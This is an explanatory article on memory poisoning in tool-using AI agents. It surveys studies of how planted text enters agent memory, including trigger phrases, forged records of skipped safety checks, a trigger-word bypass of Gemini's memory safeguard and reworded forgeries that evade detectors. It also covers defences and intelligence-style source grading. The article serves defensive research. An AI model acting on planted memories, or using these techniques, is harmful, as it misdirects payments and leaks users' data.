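# Grading the trustworthiness of remembered information in tool-using AI agents

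## How does false or hostile material get into an agent's memory?

An AI agent is a program that can take actions as well as answer questions. It is built around a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and it acts by calling tools, which are software functions that can read a mailbox, search the web, run code or send a payment. Many agents now also keep notes from one session to the next. Grading those notes means deciding how far the agent should rely on each one, given who supplied it and what has happened to it since. This matters because anyone who gets a sentence into the notes may be able to steer the agent weeks later.

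Without persistent memory, an agent starts each session with no record of earlier ones, because its model works only on the text in its context window. This limited span holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and whatever the tools return. Persistent memory is a store outside the window that survives the end of the session. Each piece of text the agent can later retrieve from it, along with any attached metadata, is a memory item. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) sort these items into facts, such as a user's preferences or a company's policies; experiences, which record what the agent did before and how it turned out; and procedures, which are routines the agent loads and follows step by step. Procedures are the most valuable target for an attacker because they directly govern what the agent does.

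### Writing, retrieving, acting

Suppose an agent helps with a small firm's accounts. In March it reads an email saying that a supplier's bank account has changed, and it saves a note of the new account number in its own words. In April the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay the supplier's latest invoice. The agent finds its note and sends the money to the new account. If a fraudster wrote the email, the firm has lost the money even though nobody typed anything hostile in April.

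When an agent reads a claim in a supplier's email, the email is the channel through which the claim reached the agent. The origin is whoever first made the claim, who may or may not be the supplier. The claim enters memory when it is written there. In some products, the model writes its own notes by calling a memory tool. In others, a separate program, such as the open-source memory system Mem0, monitors the conversation and selects what to keep. Either way, the system usually condenses the raw conversation or tool output, a step called consolidation, and the shorter version often omits the source.

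Retrieval comes next, and it mostly works by similarity of meaning. A small model turns each memory item and the new request into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that point in similar directions when the texts have similar meanings. The system then picks the few items whose embeddings are closest in direction to the request's, usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them. A request to "pay the April invoice" can therefore bring up a note about bank details even if the two share almost no words. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) also describes systems in which a second language model chooses the relevant items, and gives ChatGPT as an example of a product that instead places every stored memory in the context window.

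Then the agent acts, with the retrieved text sitting in its context window beside the user's request.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) expresses the cycle in two equations. After session t, the memory becomes Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ), where τₜ is the full record of the session and U is all the extracting, merging and rewriting the system does. Before a session begins, the agent receives cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is the user's request and ρ is the retrieval method. The system retrieves items by their relevance to xₜ. An item's origin has no effect unless a designer builds it into U and ρ, and Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism for tracking origin in current systems.

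### An attack that outlasts the session

In prompt injection, the older and better-known problem, someone hides instructions in a web page, document or email that the agent reads while working, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The attack succeeds or fails within that session. In memory poisoning, the hostile content also reaches the agent's memory store. Schneider (2026), in *Memory poisoning in AI agents*, describes an injection in February that does its damage in April, when the attacker is long gone. Yang and colleagues give an example similar to the supplier case, in which an email falsely claims that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the claim as a user preference and leak every invoice from then on.

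That email plants an instruction, whereas the supplier email plants a false fact and never tells the agent to do anything. Its claim would be ordinary if it were true, and the harm comes later, when a legitimate user makes a legitimate request. Dash and colleagues call such attacks weak-signal because nothing in the text marks it as hostile. Their example is a network manual that names a fraudulent login page as the standard one. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covered a similar warning in August 2026 from Forcepoint X-Labs, a security research group. In that attack, hidden text on a web page becomes a lasting "fact" that an agent retrieves in unrelated tasks weeks later. The same kind of note can also arise without an attacker, if a clerk at the real supplier mistypes one digit.

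A falsehood can also be spread across several records. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three cases: one corrupt record that does harm alone, several records that look harmless until the agent retrieves them together, and records that stay inert until a particular context triggers them.

### Four routes into the store

In a study presented at a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Dash and colleagues assume a weak attacker who can only leave content where the agent will read it. The attacker cannot access the memory, the system prompt or the user's messages, and does not know which model the agent runs. They still find four ways for the attacker's content to end up in memory.

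The supplier email could get the wrong account number into memory by any of four routes. It might contain an explicit request to remember the new account, and the agent might comply. Even without a request, the agent might save the bank details because its system prompt includes a standing policy to save whatever seems relevant. The account number might also survive compaction, in which the agent condenses its whole history into memory when the context window fills up. Finally, some agents write up completed tasks as reusable procedures, so after paying the supplier once, the agent might save a procedure that includes the wrong account. The study's term for these routes is "write channels", which can be confusing because the false information arrives through the same email in all four cases.

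The study lists nine weaknesses behind the four routes. Two are inherent to language models. They take in instructions and data as one stream of text, and they cannot reliably tell which statement came from where once several sources share the context window. Two more are in the prompts that developers write. The criteria for what to save are vague, and compaction prompts do not ask the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones.

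The other five are architectural. Once an agent decides to save a note, typically nothing checks it before it is saved. User messages, tool outputs and old memories all share one context. An outsider can choose when compaction happens by controlling the length of what the agent reads. Procedures that agents write for themselves are not inspected. If an agent also refines those procedures with use, it treats every run that finishes without an error as evidence that the whole procedure is sound, including the step the attacker added.

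### What attackers have needed

Studies of these attacks report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker gets the intended result. These rates are hard to compare. The result may be that an entry is stored in memory, that it is retrieved at the right moment, or that the agent takes a harmful action, and an attack needs all three to succeed. The access researchers give the attacker varies even more.

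In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) tested an attack that relies on two strong assumptions. The attacker can insert records directly into the agent's store, and the victim's request contains a trigger, a short phrase chosen in advance so that any request with it will match the planted records. They attacked a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a hospital-records agent, running on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, which are now several generations old. For the driving agent, they planted 20 records among some 23,000. Averaged over all the agents, only the attacker's examples were retrieved in 81.2% of trials, and the attack had its final effect, such as a collision, in 62.6%. The success rate above 80% given in the abstract fits the retrieval figure, not the final one.

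An attacker can plant false records without direct access to an agent's memory store, which would be hard to get. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user types ordinary-looking queries that lead the agent to produce and save the misleading record itself. In the hospital test, the agent saved a false record that one patient's data was now stored under another patient's number, so it answered a later question about the first patient with the second patient's details. The agents ran mainly on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Averaged over the experiments, 98.2% of the attack queries produced the record the attacker wanted, and 76.8% of later queries about the victim gave the result the attacker intended. The second figure ranged from 57.0% on one hospital database to 98.9% for a shopping agent.

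All this assumes that every user shares a single memory. If an agent keeps a separate memory for each user, an attacker can't use this route without taking over somebody's account.

Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, used documents to plant false records of past successes, in which the agent had supposedly completed tasks well by skipping validation or sending data to an outside address. An agent that learns from experience tends to copy what worked before. In their test with GPT-4o, 10 of 110 records were malicious, but these made up 23 of the 48 items (47.9%) retrieved over 12 routine queries. One reason is that the agent searched both by shared words and by similar meaning and kept the results of both searches, so a planted record had two chances to match.

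This evidence is weaker than it looks. The experiment measured what the agent retrieved, but not what it did afterward. The agent also had to run code in the attacker's document, and that code supplied all 110 records, including the harmless ones.

Pulipaka and colleagues studied an attack that requires less access, which they call sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker controls one document that the user asks the assistant to process. The document causes the assistant to save a made-up memory about the user, which lies dormant until a related topic comes up. The researchers measured each step separately on newer models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro).

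Models differed widely in how often they saved planted memories. When they managed their own memory, they saved false preferences and beliefs between 64.2% of the time (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 99.8% (GPT-5.5). For memories meant to change how the agent uses its tools, the rate ranged from 6.5% for Claude to 97.0% for GPT-5.4. The surrounding software accounts for part of the difference. GPT-5.5's rate fell when Pulipaka and colleagues ran it under a setup modeled on Claude's or Gemini's, while Claude mostly still resisted planted memories aimed at its actions under looser setups.

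The models differed less after the writing step. When a later task was related to the planted memory, the system retrieved it 94% to 98% of the time, and the agent, with the memory in context, behaved as the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests. When the task was unrelated, the system retrieved the memory 13% to 18% of the time. The higher retrieval rate applies to the supplier note, because the note is related to the one task in which it can do damage. For related tasks that involved tools, the full attack, including writing, retrieval and the agent's response, worked in 3.0% to 66.0% of cases, depending on the model.

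### How much depends on the memory system

An agent's model only partly determines whether planted material gets into its memory. MPBench, a benchmark by Dash and colleagues, compares two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, that both run the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. It has 3,240 test cases in six attack classes. The study counts an attack as successful if a judge model finds the planted content in the agent's memory store. It separately reports the share of written items that influenced a later session.

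| Attack class | What the attacker supplies | OpenClaw: written / then used | HERMES: written / then used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | An open request to remember something | 18.3% / 44.2% | 42.7% / 86.3% |
| Conditional command | A request that takes effect when the user next agrees to something | 67.9% / 13.8% | 76.0% / 92.8% |
| Salience-driven compaction | One claim, repeated until the summary keeps it | 45.1% / 11.3% | 85.2% / 69.9% |
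| Policy-conformant fact | A plausible false fact, with no instruction | 8.3% / 5.9% | 64.5% / 42.1% |
| False precedent | A record of a past success that never happened | 31.7% / 11.7% | 73.3% / 35.5% |
| Skill procedure | A task whose steps the agent saves as a routine | not applicable | 58.3% / 61.7% |

If we multiply the two figures in each class and average the products, roughly 43% of attempts on HERMES changed its behaviour in a later session, compared with about 5% on OpenClaw. The supplier email belongs in the fourth row, where the product is about 27% for HERMES and 0.5% for OpenClaw, with the same model in both. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves a memory only when it calls its search tool. Dash and colleagues conclude that the habits that make an agent good at long tasks also make it easier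 to poison, and the results support this, at least for these two agents. However, for email, Slack and web pages, the test supplied the hostile text in a block labelled as untrusted, while a working agent would have fetched it with a tool.

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues ran a broader comparison of five memory systems, mainly using GPT-5.6-Luna. Each run put one hostile text into one tool result in the first session, then had the agent continue with ordinary tasks. Four of the five systems stored the text in some form in about 98% of runs; Mem0, which extracts short facts, did so in 61%. Storage rates were a poor guide to harm. The attacker's goal was achieved in at least one later session in 14.5% of runs with Mem0 and 45.7% with A-MEM, a system of linked notes, with the other systems in between. When the researchers tailored the hostile text to each memory system, the rates rose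 to between 30.1% and 71.0%. The attack is less effective when the store already holds many harmless memories.

They also saw planted content spread to new records. When an agent retrieves a planted item and acts on it, the agent then saves a record of what it did, which includes the planted content. In the supplier case, the April payment would leave a second note saying that the agent had paid the supplier at the new account. By May the store would hold two items that seem to agree, though both come from the same email. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such items can make what the attacker wants look like precedent.

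### Cases in real products

Pulipaka and colleagues tried their attack on the public web versions of three assistants. It planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT with GPT-5.4, 24 of 25 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 of 25 on Kimi K2.6. The laboratory result therefore carries over to products people use. However, these rates would be misleading as estimates of everyday risk, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory.

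Google's Gemini had a related problem in 2025. According to Schneider, Gemini would not save a memory in response to instructions in a document it was summarising. The security researcher Johann Rehberger got round this with a document that instructed Gemini to save a memory if the user later said a word such as "yes" or "sure". When the user typed one of these words about some other matter, Gemini treated it as permission and saved false personal details, which it recalled in later sessions. Gemini shows a brief notice when it saves a memory. Google rated the impact as low because the attack needs the user to say the trigger word, but Schneider objects, fairly, that almost every conversation contains one. In October 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a demonstration on agents built with Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models.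 A malicious web page was enough to plant instructions that carried into later, unrelated sessions.

Researchers staged all of these attacks. In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender security team reported on the manipulation of an assistant's memory for profit, which it named AI Recommendation Poisoning. Pulipaka and colleagues cite that report as evidence that the threat is practical. Yang and colleagues also point to a May 2026 report by the security company Socket on TrapDoor, a campaign to steal cryptocurrency that reached 34 software packages. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) counted poisoned memory among four ways in which research teams had broken AI agents within ten days, and in November, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) discussed how companies should respond.

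Schneider describes an agent that has stored summaries of several weeks of email without recording where each one came from. If the agent starts to misbehave, the firm using it may be unable to find out which email was responsible.

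## Can an agent recognise a bad memory by reading it?

A firm that never recorded which email produced which note can still check the notes by reading them. A content check judges a memory item by its words. It needs no record of the item's origin, so a developer can add it to any memory system, including one already full of notes that nobody can trace. It also works well against the crudest attacks. Gao and colleagues ran 1,227 test cases on ten models. A single obviously harmful record corrupted the agent's later answer in 45.4% of cases without a defence, and in 4.8% when the system checked each record for consistency before storing it. The check reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks by less than one percentage point.

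### Screening one note at a time

The check that needs the least computation is a keyword filter, which rejects any note containing a listed word such as "skip" or "bypass". A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how improbable each note's wording is and rejects the most improbable notes. A classifier is a small model trained on labelled examples to tell harmful text from harmless text. The option that needs the most computation is a judge, a large language model that reads each note and gives a verdict or a score. The system then discards any note that falls on the wrong side of a threshold.

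Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the perplexity filter, the classifier and the judge against the AgentPoison attack on a hospital-records agent in *A-MemGuard*. With no defence, the attack reached its final goal in every trial. It still did so in 98% to 100% of trials with the filter, 91% to 100% with the classifier and 72% to 100% with the judge, depending on the agent's model and retrieval method. In one configuration, the classifier also cut the agent's accuracy on harmless tasks from 83.0% to 19.1%.

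Judges do better on some material. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, a judge at the writing stage cut the overall corruption rate from 62.6% to 17.8%. But *FACTWASH* (2026), a study of how memory systems rewrite hearsay as fact, found that a judge missed 14 of the 20 misleading notes that a human had flagged in a real system's output. According to its explanations, the judge passed a note if the main claim survived the rewriting.

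In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026), Sunil, Sinha and colleagues used a graded score instead of a verdict. They attacked an agent that answers questions about clinical records, using MINJA-style queries that redirect one patient's number to another's. A guard model gave each candidate note a trust score from 0 to 1, based on whether the agent's code was safe and relevant and whether the answer was right. Further checks looked for typical redirection phrases. Only notes with high scores entered memory, and the scores decayed with age so the agent would eventually stop retrieving old notes.

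The researchers sent 101 poisoned queries to each of two models, which served as both agent and guard. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 candidate notes reached the scoring stage, and the system rejected all of them, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system stored 82 of 151 candidates, 54 of which were poison. All 82 had a perfect score of 1.0, so no threshold at retrieval could have separated the 54 from the other 28. These errors occurred even though the scoring used the dataset's correct answers, which a working agent would not have. Two runs on older models can't establish a general rule, but they show that a guard's confidence can be a poor measure of safety.

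Reading notes one at a time also misses harm that depends on several of them. Gao and colleagues give an example with three messages: a company has two deployment environments, the new one is faster, and the new one has a certain address, which belongs to the attacker. With the consistency check in place, the corruption rate was still 22.5% in cases like this, and 27.8% in cases where a record had no effect until a later context triggered it. When the researchers removed the whole set of fragments from what the agent retrieved, 88.9% of the corrupted answers became correct.

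This can also happen without an attacker. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) found that plausible facts can combine into a memory that is unsupported as a whole, and that more detailed checking can reject valid memories. The deployment example is only partly a problem of combination, because its third message is false on its own and the check cannot detect that.

### The same sentence can be true or false

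Suppose an agent reads an email and saves the note "The supplier's account number now ends in 4471". The note is true if the supplier sent the email and false if a fraudster did. A checker that sees only the note must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) makes the general point that no content scanner can detect falsity without knowing the answer.

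Instructions are easier to catch because they have a recognisable form. "Forward all invoices to this address" is a command, and a supplier's email should not contain commands for the agent, whatever they ask for. Consolidation can remove this clue. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that a note the agent wrote after reading a hostile document is a genuine model summary, with text that looks just like a summary of a harmless document.

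This argument doesn't apply to notes that contradict well-known facts, because a language model can use its own knowledge to reject them. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) looks for such knowledge by measuring how the model's internal states shift in response to counterfactual questions about a memory. The method separated false memories from sound ones with an AUROC between 76.2% and 96.7%, where guessing would score 50%. It requires access to the model's internals, and it probably can't help with a fact the model never learned, such as a supplier's account number.

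Wording can also mark a claim as risky. A change of bank details deserves more suspicion than a change of office hours. But a filter that rejected every claimed change of bank details would also reject the real ones.

### Comparing notes with one another

An agent can compare a note with its other memories, which may contradict it. In the clinical-record study, Sunil and colleagues found that these other memories can weaken an attack even when nobody has designed a defence. When the agents' memory was empty, attacks succeeded in 62% of trials with GPT-4o-mini and 52.9% with Llama 3.1 8B. When the agents started with six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to 6.7% and 0% respectively.

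With GPT-4o-mini, the honest records mostly kept the agent from retrieving the poisoned ones. With Llama, the injection still worked almost every time, but the model followed the pattern of the honest records. The protection weakened when the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, and attack success rose again to 38% and 27.3%.

Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be very hard to attack this way. They are extrapolating a long way from six records, one pair of patients and one question. Their agent retrieved records by counting the character edits needed to turn one text into another, which favours any record that contains the targeted patient's number. An agent that searches by meaning might behave differently.

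A-MemGuard makes the comparison a deliberate step. The agent usually retrieves four notes for a request, and the model separately writes out the reasoning each note would lead to. The system condenses each piece of reasoning into a chain of entities and relations, scores how far the chain diverges from the others, and drops the note if the score exceeds a threshold. It keeps the rejected chain as a "lesson". If the agent's final plan resembles a stored lesson, the agent has to revise the plan before acting.

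Wei and colleagues report that this defence cuts attack success by more than 95%. On the hospital-records agent, that figure matches the retrieval stage, where success fell from 100% to about 2% or less. The attack still reached its final goal in 6.4% to 36.2% of trials. On a question-answering agent, it did so in 18% to 43% of trials, down from 28% to 54%. Comparing eight notes instead of two cut final success on the hospital agent from 42.1% to 4.3%. Sunil and colleagues found that retrieving more notes helped the attack, because their agent read everything it retrieved without comparing the notes, and each extra one could be poisoned.

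An agent can check a memory by comparison only if it has other relevant memories. The adapted version of A-MemGuard in the *MemForm* benchmark (2026) skips validation when only one record bears on a request, because a single record can't form a consensus. *ConsistencyGate* (2026), which checks each new fact against stored memory, shows that this method can both accept false notes and reject true ones. It rejected a note that put "painting" where memory had "dancing", but it admitted a note about a dance class with a corrupted date because the class itself fitted what was stored. It also rejected a true note about a car show because memory supported it only indirectly.

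Wei and colleagues also assume that most stored memories are genuine, but an attacker who can write to the store repeatedly can make that assumption false. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes FARMA, an attack that forges the agent's record of its own reasoning. The attacker needs write access to memory, for instance through a compromised plugin. FARMA then adds notes, labelled as the agent's verified work, that falsely record a safety check as already complete. Later notes cite earlier ones as precedent, until the forgeries form the consensus. In tests on a hospital-records agent, the agent skipped validation in all 50 trials on each of three models, and neither a keyword filter nor A-MemGuard lowered that rate. When the agent also had competing evidence, A-MemGuard helped slightly, reducing the attack's success rate from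 52% to 46% for a question-answering agent and from 48% to 38% for a shopping agent.

The decisive layer of SENTINEL, the defence in the same paper, checks a memory's text for signs of forgery, such as a claim of more past runs than the store contains, a suspiciously perfect record or a high density of stock phrases. SENTINEL reduced FARMA's success rate to 0% on the hospital and shopping agents and 6% on the question-answering agent, and rejected none of 326 genuine notes. The test favoured SENTINEL because its list of phrases came from FARMA's own templates. Karamchandani and colleagues acknowledge that it does little to stop an attacker who knows the patterns and paraphrases around them.

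In *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave a language model the list of signals and asked it to reword the forgeries. Its first attempt got past their reproduction of SENTINEL. In their larger test of reworded notes on GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 98% of trials without a defence and 100% with SENTINEL. The same notes worked in only 44% of trials on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which often missed the hint that a check was already done.

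SENTINEL also blocked a third of the cases in which the agent really had run a check and could safely skip it, even though it made no errors on the 326 genuine notes. The difference arises because one of the three styles of genuine note that Rahman and Kim tested reads like an audit log, and SENTINEL rejected that style. Its rate of false alarms therefore depends on how an agent writes. A detector of unusual notes did somewhat better because it blocked no genuine skips, but it still let 85% of the reworded attacks succeed on the two GPT models. Genuine notes and reworded forgeries had similar familiarity scores, ranging from 0.111 to 0.286 and from 0.100 to 0.294 respectively, which gave the detector little basis for separating them.

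### Patterns in metadata and tool calls

A detector can also ignore the wording of notes and look at how they arrived. *MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) calculates three quantities for each batch of retrieved notes: the share of pairs written close together in time, the overlap in who wrote them, and the largest share that came from one context, such as a single session. In its example, an agent retrieves four notes on whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich. Three wrongly say yes, and all three came from one writer in one session within four seconds. The three quantities are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.75, which combine into a score of 0.91, above the alarm threshold of 0.78.

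Across four open-weight models, a judge reading the notes caught 38% of poisoned batches on average, and none on Mistral-7B. Checking the metadata alone caught 99%. The combined system wrongly flagged 9.6% of clean batches, and its detection rate fell to 47% when the attacker disguised all three patterns. It needs at least two planted notes in a batch, so it could not detect a single note from the fraudulent supplier email.

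Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, tried a different trace, the order of an agent's tool calls. An agent must look up an address planted in memory before it can send data there. Leong found that the lookup came first in all 289 successful attacks where a logged memory call was the only way to get the address. But an uncompromised agent that looks up a deadline and then emails the team leaves the same trace. Across 4,160 harmless sessions on 13 models, a detector that looks for this order raised an alarm in 24.7% of sessions when lookups were optional and 57.6% when they were mandatory. If one session in a hundred were an attack, fewer than 4% of the alarms would be real.

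The method still failed when it also checked the recipient, flagging 58 of 129 legitimate emails to people outside the organisation. If the software places memories in the context window without a logged call, there is no lookup to detect. Leong had recommended the pattern as a first-stage filter but has withdrawn that advice.

### Checking against the world

Rahman and Kim's own defence relies on a separate log instead of looking for signs of forgery in the note. Trusted code records each safety check in the log as the agent runs it, and a secret key makes any tampering with the log detectable. When the agent proposes to skip a check because a note marks it as done, the system allows this only if the log contains a record of that check on the same subject. With this defence, the attack failed in every trial on all three models, and the system blocked no genuine skips.

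This works because the claim concerns something the system itself did. The protection covers only decisions that a developer has connected to the log, and an entry can go stale if the underlying data changes. For claims about patients, Sunil and colleagues similarly suggest checking any redirection of a patient's number against a database that the agent can't alter.

The accounts agent has no such database for its supplier's bank details. It may have an older note with the previous account number, but that number would conflict with the new one even if the change were genuine. The agent can hold the payment until the bookkeeper has phoned the supplier on a number that was on file before the email arrived.

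## How do intelligence analysts grade sources and reports, and how well does it work?

Before the bookkeeper phones the supplier, the firm doesn't know who sent the email or whether the new account number is right. Intelligence officers face the same two questions when they get information from an informant or an intercepted signal and can't check it at once. During the Second World War, the Naval Intelligence Division of the British Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy, began answering them separately by giving each report a letter for its source and a number for its content. Officers now call this the Admiralty Code or the NATO System, and it remains part of NATO's joint intelligence doctrine.

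### The letters and the numbers

The letter grades source reliability, or how dependable the source has been. The number grades information credibility, or how likely this particular report is to be true. Each is judged independently of the other. The wording has changed between editions of the doctrine, and the definitions in this table follow Icard (2024), *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*.

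| Grade | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | No doubts about the source's authenticity, trustworthiness or competence; a record of complete reliability |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubts; most of its past information was valid |
| C | Fairly reliable | Some doubts; it has given valid information before |
| D | Not usually reliable | Significant doubts; it has given valid information before |
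| E | Unreliable | Not authentic, trustworthy or competent; a record of invalid information |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | No basis for grading the source |
| 1 | Confirmed | Independent sources confirm it, and it fits the other information |
| 2 | Probably true | Unconfirmed, but it fits the other information |
| 3 | Possibly true | Unconfirmed, but it agrees with some of the other information |
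| 4 | Doubtfully true | Unconfirmed but possible; there is no other information |
| 5 | Improbable | Unconfirmed, and other information contradicts it |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | No basis for grading the report |

A report graded A3 is possibly true and comes from a completely reliable source. The analyst who reads the grade is often not the officer who assigned it, so the letter and number have to convey the officer's whole judgement. An agent's memory system splits the work the same way if it grades a note when saving it and relies on that grade weeks later.

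F and 6 mean "cannot be judged", although they are at the bottom of their scales. A new informant gets an F because there is no record to grade, and may turn out to be excellent. These grades are easy to misread. *Source Rating*, one practitioner's online guide for cyber threat intelligence, uses D for sources of unknown reliability and redefines F as "unreliable or deceptive", to be excluded from decisions entirely. Anyone who reads a standard F that way will discard every new source. Icard cites experiments in which professionals instead gave F and 6 probabilities between those of the favourable and unfavourable grades, as if "cannot be judged" meant "about average".

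The doctrine tells officers to judge the two scales independently. A good source can pass on a rumour, and a known liar can tell the truth. There is also a mathematical reason to keep them apart. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, says that

odds after the report = odds before the report × (chance the source would report this if true ÷ chance the source would report this if false).

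Suppose everything else known about a claim gives it a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. If the source is nine times as likely to make the claim when it is true as when it is false, the odds become 9 to 4, or about 69%. If the source is equally likely to make it either way, the chance stays at 20%. In the Code, the number roughly informs the starting chance, and the letter roughly informs how much more likely the source is to make the claim when it is true than when it is false. If the officer has already let the source's reputation affect the number, an analyst who combines the two grades counts that reputation twice.

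### Grading the supplier's email

The sender of this email should be graded F, because the firm doesn't know that the supplier wrote it and an unidentified sender has no record. The supplier itself might earn a B, since it has sent correct invoices for years.

The number is harder to assign. If the agent has no earlier note of the supplier's bank details, the definitions allow either a 4 or a 6, an overlap Icard points out, because both describe a lack of other information. If the agent does have the old account number, the email contradicts it and gets a 5, even if the change is genuine. A careful officer would therefore grade the email F4, F5 or F6, and any of these is a good reason to phone the supplier.

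If the supplier confirms the change by phone, the firm has learned who its first source was, so that source's grade rises from F to B. Strictly speaking, the firm still has no second source, but the first should be enough for a claim about the supplier's own bank account.

Police forces use shorter versions of the Admiralty Code. The British version has three grades for the source (reliable, untested and not reliable) and five for the information, while Europol's has four of each. Both distinguish what a source knows directly from what it heard from somebody else, which the original does not. Some software also uses the original Code. *Reliability and Confidence*, part of the manual for OpenCTI, a platform that stores reports of cyberattacks, explains that the ratings affect which duplicate records the platform merges and which incoming data it filters.

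### What happens when officers assign the grades

The earliest field evidence comes from a US Army exercise that Baker, McKendry and Mace described in 1968. Fewer than half of the reports carried any grades, according to Samet's *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (1975). Icard counts 695 joint grades, and in 608 of them (87%) the letter and the number had the same rank (A1, B2, C3 and so on to F6). B2 alone made up about three-quarters.

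More than half of the 36 possible combinations never appeared, including A5 (an improbable report from a completely reliable source) and E1 (a confirmed report from an unreliable one). The two scales are separate so that officers can record cases like these. The officers also gave every report from an unknown source a 6, so in practice the supplier's email could not have been an F5.

Some agreement between the scales is natural because good sources tend to send true reports, but this doesn't explain the near-total agreement as easily. Miron and colleagues found in 1978 that officers use a source's reliability as a cue to the credibility of its report, but not the reverse. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, psychologists who study intelligence analysis, suggest that officers choose B2 in particular because it shows that a report is worth having without making them look overconfident or uncritical.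 In the supplier case, an officer who recognised the supplier's name might give the email a B for reliability, give it a 2 for credibility because of the B, and pass on a fraudulent email graded B2.

Baker and Mace then compared the grades that officers on an intelligence course gave with the course's official answers. The officers' letter grades differed from the answers about 15% of the time, and their number grades differed 49% of the time. Giving them a flow diagram of simple questions made no difference. Samet concluded that these studies could not show whether the scales or the officers were at fault, and designed an experiment to test how officers understand the grades.

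### What happens when analysts read them

In an earlier study, from 1967, Meeland and Rhyne measured how much confidence people place in each grade relative to the others. People had six times as much confidence in a B1 as in an F5, and as much in an A source as in a C, a D and an E source combined. But these ratios don't measure how likely a B1 is to be true.

Samet therefore asked for probabilities. The subjects were 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course, 16 of whom had never used the scales before the course. They compared 100 pairs of reports with different grades and judged which report in each pair was more likely to be true. They also estimated how often a given letter would accompany a given number, and how likely a report with each grade or combination of grades was to be true. Two weeks later they repeated the tasks. Another 12 officers completed both sessions,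 but Samet excluded them because their answers were incoherent, so the results may overstate how well the average user does.

About a quarter of the captains treated the scales as independent, as the doctrine requires, and the rest treated them as highly correlated. Icard also reports that, for 35 of the 37 captains, the number accounted for 76.6% of the probability they gave a joint grade and the letter for 23.4%. So officers rely more on the source when they assign a grade and more on the content when they read one. An analyst who trusts a 2 because it seems to describe the report may be trusting the first officer's opinion of the source.

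Each captain's probabilities were fairly steady over the two weeks, but they varied widely between captains. The same captain might also choose an A3 over a C1 as the more likely report, then give the C1 a higher probability. In a third of cases, the probabilities either contradicted the earlier choice or were tied and so didn't explain it. Most captains were inconsistent at least once. The captains rated the system only "slightly adequate" for the Army's needs.

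Fifty years later, *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger test, with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. The participants saw grades without any report attached, and were told only that the imaginary information was top secret. Everyone judged A1, A5, E1 and E5. Half also judged A3 and C1, and the other half C5 and E3. On scales from 0 to 100, they estimated how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They answered every question except the one about trustworthiness twice, so that the study could measure how repeatable their answers were.

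Better source grades (the letters) and better content grades (the numbers) raised the ratings by almost the same amount. A good content grade helped more when the source grade was also good. The analysts rated E1 (the worst source with the best content) as slightly more accurate than A5 (the best source with the worst content). They showed no preference between A3 and C1 or between C5 and E3, and the public showed none for any pair.

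When Kelly and colleagues changed one word in the question and asked how trustworthy the information was, the analysts preferred the item with the better source in all three pairs, so they now chose A5 over E1. The public did the same in two of the three pairs. The question was about the information, but "trustworthy" apparently made people think of whoever supplied it. A developer who asks a language model to score a note's "trustworthiness" should at least consider whether the word leads the model to judge the source instead, because that would help a fraudster impersonating a good supplier.

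The near-equal weighting also conflicts with the 1975 results, which showed a threefold preference for content. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the captains may have had more reason to focus on content because they had plausible reports to read. Their own study isolates the effect of the grades but leaves out the material an analyst would normally have.

### Do mismatched grades confuse people?

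*Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (Mandel, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) found that analysts who judged the same grade twice gave more similar answers when its letter and number agreed, as in A1, than when they conflicted, as in A5. This suggests that conflicting grades are harder to judge.

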